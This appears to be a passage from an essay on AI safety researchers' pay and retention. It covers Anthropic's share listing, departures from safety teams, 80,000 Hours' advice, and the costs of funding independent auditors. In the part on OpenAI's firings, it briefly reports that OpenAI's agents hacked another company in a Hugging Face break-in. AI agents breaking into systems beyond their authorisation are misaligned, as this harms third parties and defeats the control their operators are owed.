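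But the listing also increased the amount staff would lose by leaving before their shares vested. Investors paid $83 a share, up from about $25.91 in the April sale, so unvested shares worth $350,000 in April were worth about $1.1 million at the listing price. On 30 June, unvested options made up 49% of the paper value of all Anthropic's outstanding options. The filing doesn't show how that value is spread across the staff, so it's unclear how many alignment researchers have a large sum still to vest.

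It is too soon to tell whether stock market listings will do more to draw staff to AI companies or to make them harder to keep. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that large financial rewards could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the company's mission. But current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that shares in companies yet to list, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, were among the things drawing people away from DeepMind. OpenAI, which reportedly hopes to list in 2027, still has that attraction.

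### Do the documented cases fit?

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the clearest case of someone leaving when it cost the most money to do so. He had worked at OpenAI from 2023 and joined Anthropic in May 2026, four months before he left. He told Mills he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

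The case shows that unvested shares don't keep everyone at a company, but it is little evidence of how many people stay because of them. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which made the loss easier to bear. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he worked on pretraining, so he left a capabilities team rather than a safety team. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

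Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and said he gave up shares so that he could criticise the company.

Mills writes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". This pattern would fit the idea that people wait for their shares, but it would also appear if vesting had no effect, because anyone who has spent several years at a company will usually have some vested shares.

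It is just as hard to tell why people stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He remained at the company, which he believes "is trying its best". He may stay because he thinks he can do the most good there, because of his shares, or for both reasons, and his statement doesn't show which.

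The companies could test this directly, because they know when each employee's shares vest. A jump in resignations just after vesting dates would show that some people had been waiting for their shares. Comparing safety teams with other teams would show whether alignment researchers wait less.

### Departures from safety teams, 2024–2026

In the first months of 2024, OpenAI lost eight people known for their concerns about safety. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI reportedly fired two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

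Some of those who left OpenAI stayed in industry. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Ilya Sutskever, the other Superalignment leader, started a company, Safe Superintelligence. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where the former MATS fellow Thomas Larsen now works. OpenAI's safety work lost all three, but only Kokotajlo moved from a company to a nonprofit.

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because she feared that its plans for advertising in ChatGPT would give it an incentive to manipulate users. Her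 objection had little to do with alignment in the narrow sense.

The eight people New York Magazine interviewed also left for different reasons. Some feared losing control of the technology, some opposed military work, and some thought that research on unemployment and social change would go better outside a company. Former employees have set up AVERI, an independent auditing organisation. Outside work attracts people like these partly because they can check the companies without answering to them, and higher company pay wouldn't replace that independence.

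In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers believe that OpenAI fired them for putting safety first. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR without giving details. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. Either way, these exits aren't evidence about what the researchers wanted or how much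 pay mattered to them.

### Why a list of departures doesn't give a rate

Lists such as NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* group Coxon, Sharma, Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and William Saunders as researchers who quit. These lists mix safety and capabilities staff and don't give the number who stayed, which is needed to work out the share who left. For example, eight departures would be 20% of OpenAI's safety-minded staff if it had 40 in early 2024, but 5% if it had 160.

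A growing list of departures doesn't necessarily mean that people are becoming more likely to leave. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in under two years. If the same share of staff had left each month, the number of monthly departures would have grown just as fast.

Journalists are more likely to cover people who are senior or who leave with a warning. A junior alignment researcher who quietly moves to METR, starts a postdoc, or transfers from a safety team to a pretraining team won't make the news. The lists probably exaggerate the share of leavers who go in protest, but they also miss an unknown number of ordinary departures, so they could make the total look too high or too low.

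A better estimate would come from listing everyone who worked on a company's alignment papers in a given year and looking up their employer and team two years later. This would include people who left quietly. Moves within a company would be harder to find, and would probably require asking the researchers themselves.

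## Should the pay gap be narrowed, and what would it take?

The case for narrowing the pay gap is strongest for jobs whose value depends on independence from AI companies, such as auditing, teaching and government work, and much weaker for research that needs a company's unreleased models. Closing a $300,000 gap for 200 researchers would cost at least $60 million a year. Donors could afford that now that Anthropic's staff have started giving away their shares, but some of the researchers would then be checking the company whose shares fund their pay.

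### Is a move to a company a loss?

The Future of Life Institute thinks so, even when the person joins a safety team. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons. It argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this while companies spend most of their resources on making systems work rather than making them safe. It adds that a researcher who does find something important may have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

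When alignment researchers join AI companies, outside investigators and governments also lose their expertise. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently because its staff don't work for OpenAI. A government that wants to regulate AI needs people who can judge whether a company's safety claims are true.

The loss of teaching could be larger, since a professor who trains one alignment PhD student a year would train 20 over two decades. But computing departments reported losing only 20 faculty members to non-academic jobs in 2025. If company pay is leaving universities with fewer teachers, it is probably doing so mostly by attracting people before they become professors.

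80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) makes the case for joining. Safety staff at these companies may have stronger models, more computing power, better information and better collaborators than outsiders. People who write safety policies can work directly with those who have to follow them. 80,000 Hours thinks someone in such a job can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

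Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Critics see motivated reasoning, since Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. He may still be right, but these ties are a reason to want some of the people assessing his argument to be paid by someone other than Anthropic.

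Much of this dispute is about whether companies act on what their safety researchers find. A researcher who invents a good technique is in the right place at a company that adopts it within weeks, but might do more good by publishing from outside if commercial pressure leads the company to ignore inconvenient results.

80,000 Hours summarises its recommendation as "it's complicated". It generally advises against work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, and most jobs at these companies are of this kind, but it allows exceptions. It thinks building larger models speeds up progress the most, while fine-tuning and applications matter less. It tells readers to judge both the company and the role, and to be willing to leave.

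80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the argument that taking a harmful job makes no difference because someone else would have done it anyway. A job offer suggests that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that companies are short of talent. The same reasoning applies to nonprofits. If METR loses its first choice to Anthropic, it can hire its second choice, but it loses whatever the first would have done better.

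Critics think 80,000 Hours is too friendly to the companies. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless and of neglecting serious safety work. Raemon didn't think the board should advertise Anthropic's jobs either, but found that case less clear. 80,000 Hours kept listing some OpenAI jobs. It argued that some work, such as preventing the theft of models, makes the world better off even when done at a reckless company.

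In its guide, last substantially revised in August 2024, 80,000 Hours warns about "golden handcuffs", meaning pay so high that people stay in jobs they think they should leave. It also warns that governments and outside evaluators might be wary of hiring someone with a financial stake in an AI company. Anthropic has since raised its advertised salaries and listed on the stock market, and both problems have probably grown with its share price.

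In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that its job board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI was progressing faster than expected. The change may steer more experienced people towards AI, but it doesn't show which employers they should choose.

The most convincing view seems to be that the answer depends on the role. Someone who studies the internals of unreleased models can do little of that work outside an AI company, whereas an auditor on the company's payroll isn't independent. A theorist could work almost anywhere. If pay rose for every outside job, some of the money would therefore go toward drawing people away from where they are most useful.

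### The cost of matching company pay

The bottom of Anthropic's advertised pay range is about $300,000 a year more than a typical computing postdoc earns. Closing that gap for 200 researchers would cost about $60 million a year.

The actual cost would be higher, because employers can rarely raise pay only for the people companies want to hire. If each of the 200 has one colleague on the same pay scale who gets the same raise, the cost doubles to $120 million. Payroll taxes and pension contributions would add more.

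Some of the money would also go to people who would have stayed anyway. In the earlier invented example, the extra pay researchers need to join a company is spread evenly from $0 to $400,000. Suppose all 200 researchers have a company offer and outside employers close the gap in two steps.

| Remaining gap | Researchers who stay outside | Yearly cost of raises | Cost per additional person kept |
|---|---|---|---|
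| $300,000 | 50 | $0 | – |
| $150,000 | 125 | $18.75 million | $250,000 |
| $0 | 200 | $60 million | $550,000 for each of the last 75 |

Halving the pay gap keeps 75 more people, and closing the rest of it keeps another 75. The second step costs more than twice as much as the first, because the 125 people who were already staying also get another raise. With preferences like these, halving the gap is much better value than closing it.

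If nonprofits raised their pay, companies could respond by raising theirs. They could also hire other candidates, since they seem to have more willing applicants than openings. Higher nonprofit pay might then change who works at the companies without changing how many people do. That could still be worthwhile if it helped nonprofits hire the best auditors.

Raises totaling $60 million a year would be a major commitment for Coefficient Giving, the main philanthropic funder of AI safety. In early 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on a call for technical safety research. It has given more than $8 billion to all causes since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That averages about $670 million a year. The raises would equal 9% of that average, or 18% if Coefficient's total giving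 is only half as large, as a comparison Transformer made in March implies. They would take a much larger share of its safety budget, because AI safety is only one of its causes.

### Other ways to keep people outside companies

Funders don't have to match company pay. The table uses figures from earlier sections to show what it would cost to help 200 people in different ways.

| Remedy | Assumption for each person | Yearly cost for 200 people |
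|---|---|---|
| Close the pay gap | $300,000 | $60 million |
| Computing grants | $16,000 a month, the most MATS offers | $38.4 million |
| Raise new professors' pay to Anthropic's minimum | $179,000 on top of a full year's pay | $35.8 million |
| PhD places | $40,000 stipend and $2,000 for research, with tuition extra | $8.4 million |

METR is the best example of a nonprofit that has raised its salaries to compete, though it is unclear how much this has helped it hire. Funders that set stipends can also change pay directly. The Future of Life Institute could double the stipends of all 17 of its listed fellows for $680,000 a year, or less if some have graduated.

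Governments can create special pay scales. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, or about $190,000. Roughly half of that maximum was a civil-service salary and the rest was an allowance for technical skills, which lets the institute pay specialists more without raising the pay of every civil servant on the same grade. The maximum is within the range that Apollo Research offers in London, but far below San Francisco salaries. Raising 50 people from £145,000 to £200,000 would cost £2.75 million a year, which is small for a national government. Defending the salaries to voters and other civil servants might be harder than funding them.

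The institute has hired ARENA and MATS alumni, so it can attract alignment researchers at these salaries. But these hires don't show how many others turned down the institute for a company job.

Universities have a similar problem, because a new professor on $350,000 would earn more than most full professors. Endowing the $179,000 top-up permanently would cost about $4.5 million per professor, assuming the university spends 4% of the endowment each year. Funding more posts at normal salaries may do more good, because some researchers would accept a professor's salary but can't get a professorship.

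PhD places are cheaper still, but their effect is to increase the number of people who can do alignment research and to postpone the choice of sector for five years or more. The existing schemes have too few known outcomes to show whether funded students then stay out of companies.

Joint appointments between a university and an AI company cost donors little, because the company pays for its share of the researcher's time. They can keep a good researcher teaching, but a professor who holds OpenAI shares isn't an independent judge of OpenAI. A post split between a university and the nonprofit METR would avoid this conflict of interest, though donors would have to pay for more of it.

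Computing grants suit people who would leave mainly because they can't afford to run experiments. They don't help with rent or provide access to unreleased models. MATS now matches Anthropic's fellowship on computing, which allows a partial test. If computing was the main attraction of Anthropic's programme, people with offers from both should now choose MATS more often.

### Would higher pay attract less committed people?

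Dario Amodei has made a version of this objection about his competitors. When Meta tried to recruit Anthropic's staff with enormous offers in 2025, he said, according to TechRepublic, that Meta was trying to buy something that can't be bought, "alignment with the mission". He also said that several employees had refused even to talk to Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic pays very well too, so if Amodei is right about his staff, high pay and commitment can coexist. As their employer, though, he isn't a neutral judge of their commitment.

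Experiments in public-service hiring have had mixed results. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied recruitment for a Mexican government development programme that advertised 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others, chosen at random. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, with no sign that they cared less about public service. It also made people more likely to accept an offer.

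In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) found a drawback to higher pay when she varied what candidates in Uganda expected to earn as village health promoters. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants, but they also made the job seem less useful to the community and discouraged the most socially motivated people from applying. Socially motivated people who took the job stayed longer and performed better.

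The results may differ because the Ugandan job was new, so the pay was one of the few clues to what it involved. Most alignment researchers already know what METR does, and a higher salary is unlikely to make them think it has stopped caring about safety. A new organisation with no reputation should perhaps be more careful about offering high pay. Both experiments involved salaries far below $400,000, so they are only a rough guide.

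Low pay is also a poor test of commitment, because it favours people with savings and no dependants. A committed researcher with student debt may have to turn down a job that a less committed but wealthier one can accept. Employers can learn more about commitment from a work trial, or from whether someone was already doing safety research when it paid badly.

### Paying for it with company wealth

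Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which made the pledges worth about $21 billion. At the November share listing price, the pledges were worth $112 billion. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them.

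About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. For each share an employee donates, the company donates three if the employee's offer letter dates from before 17 May 2024, and one otherwise.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, TechCrunch estimates that Anthropic's staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the company's match could be worth $53 billion. The average match would be about $2.30 per dollar pledged, which implies that longer-serving staff made roughly two-thirds of the pledges by value. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share, into a public benefit fund. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, which has little to do with alignment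 salaries.

Much less has been donated so far. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that staff donated in August, and paid it in October with about 28 million non-voting shares. The staff's own gifts must have been worth between about $670 million, if everyone qualified for the three-to-one match, and $2 billion, if nobody did. The October payment equaled about 5% of the more than 550 million shares that Anthropic has reserved for pledges made before the end of September.

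Nonprofits may have received only a fraction of these gifts. Some employees give through donor-advised funds, accounts that let people donate shares now and recommend grants later. Many employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) focuses on what the match costs other investors, who may not want it to stay this generous.

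Not all the money will go to AI safety, either. Global health and animal welfare charities are preparing for donations, and some employees give to political campaigns. But safety salaries would need only a small part of the total. A $1.5 billion endowment, which is less than the company's match for August alone, would cover the $60 million indefinitely if it paid out 4% a year and the pay gap stopped growing.

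Recipients would have to plan for the money to shrink or stop. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price within a week of listing. A nonprofit that raised salaries because it had been promised shares might have to cut pay when the company was in trouble, which could be when outside scrutiny mattered most. It could reduce the risk by selling donated shares immediately and saving enough to cover several years of raises before promising any. Three years of raises for 200 researchers would cost $180 million.

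Some nonprofits had counted on grants from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in 2022. Some of them faced demands to return money they had already received. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that nonprofits wouldn't have to return donations from Anthropic's staff even if the AI industry collapsed, because the staff earned their shares legitimately.

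Selling the shares doesn't solve the conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has said Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that hopes for further donations has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares.

Nonprofits differ on whether they accept money from AI companies and their staff. METR takes none from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it has usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI companies. FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from the companies' staff when Transformer checked in March.

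Avoiding Anthropic's money altogether is difficult. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's biggest funder, was an early investor in the company. KSL reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. She has an interest in saying so, but groups that want to halt AI development are unlikely to get much funding from people whose wealth depends on it.

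Donors could reduce the conflict by dividing up what they fund. Anthropic's staff could pay for PhD places, computing grants and professorships in alignment theory, where independence from the company matters less. Donors without ties to AI companies could then spend more of their money on auditors' salaries.
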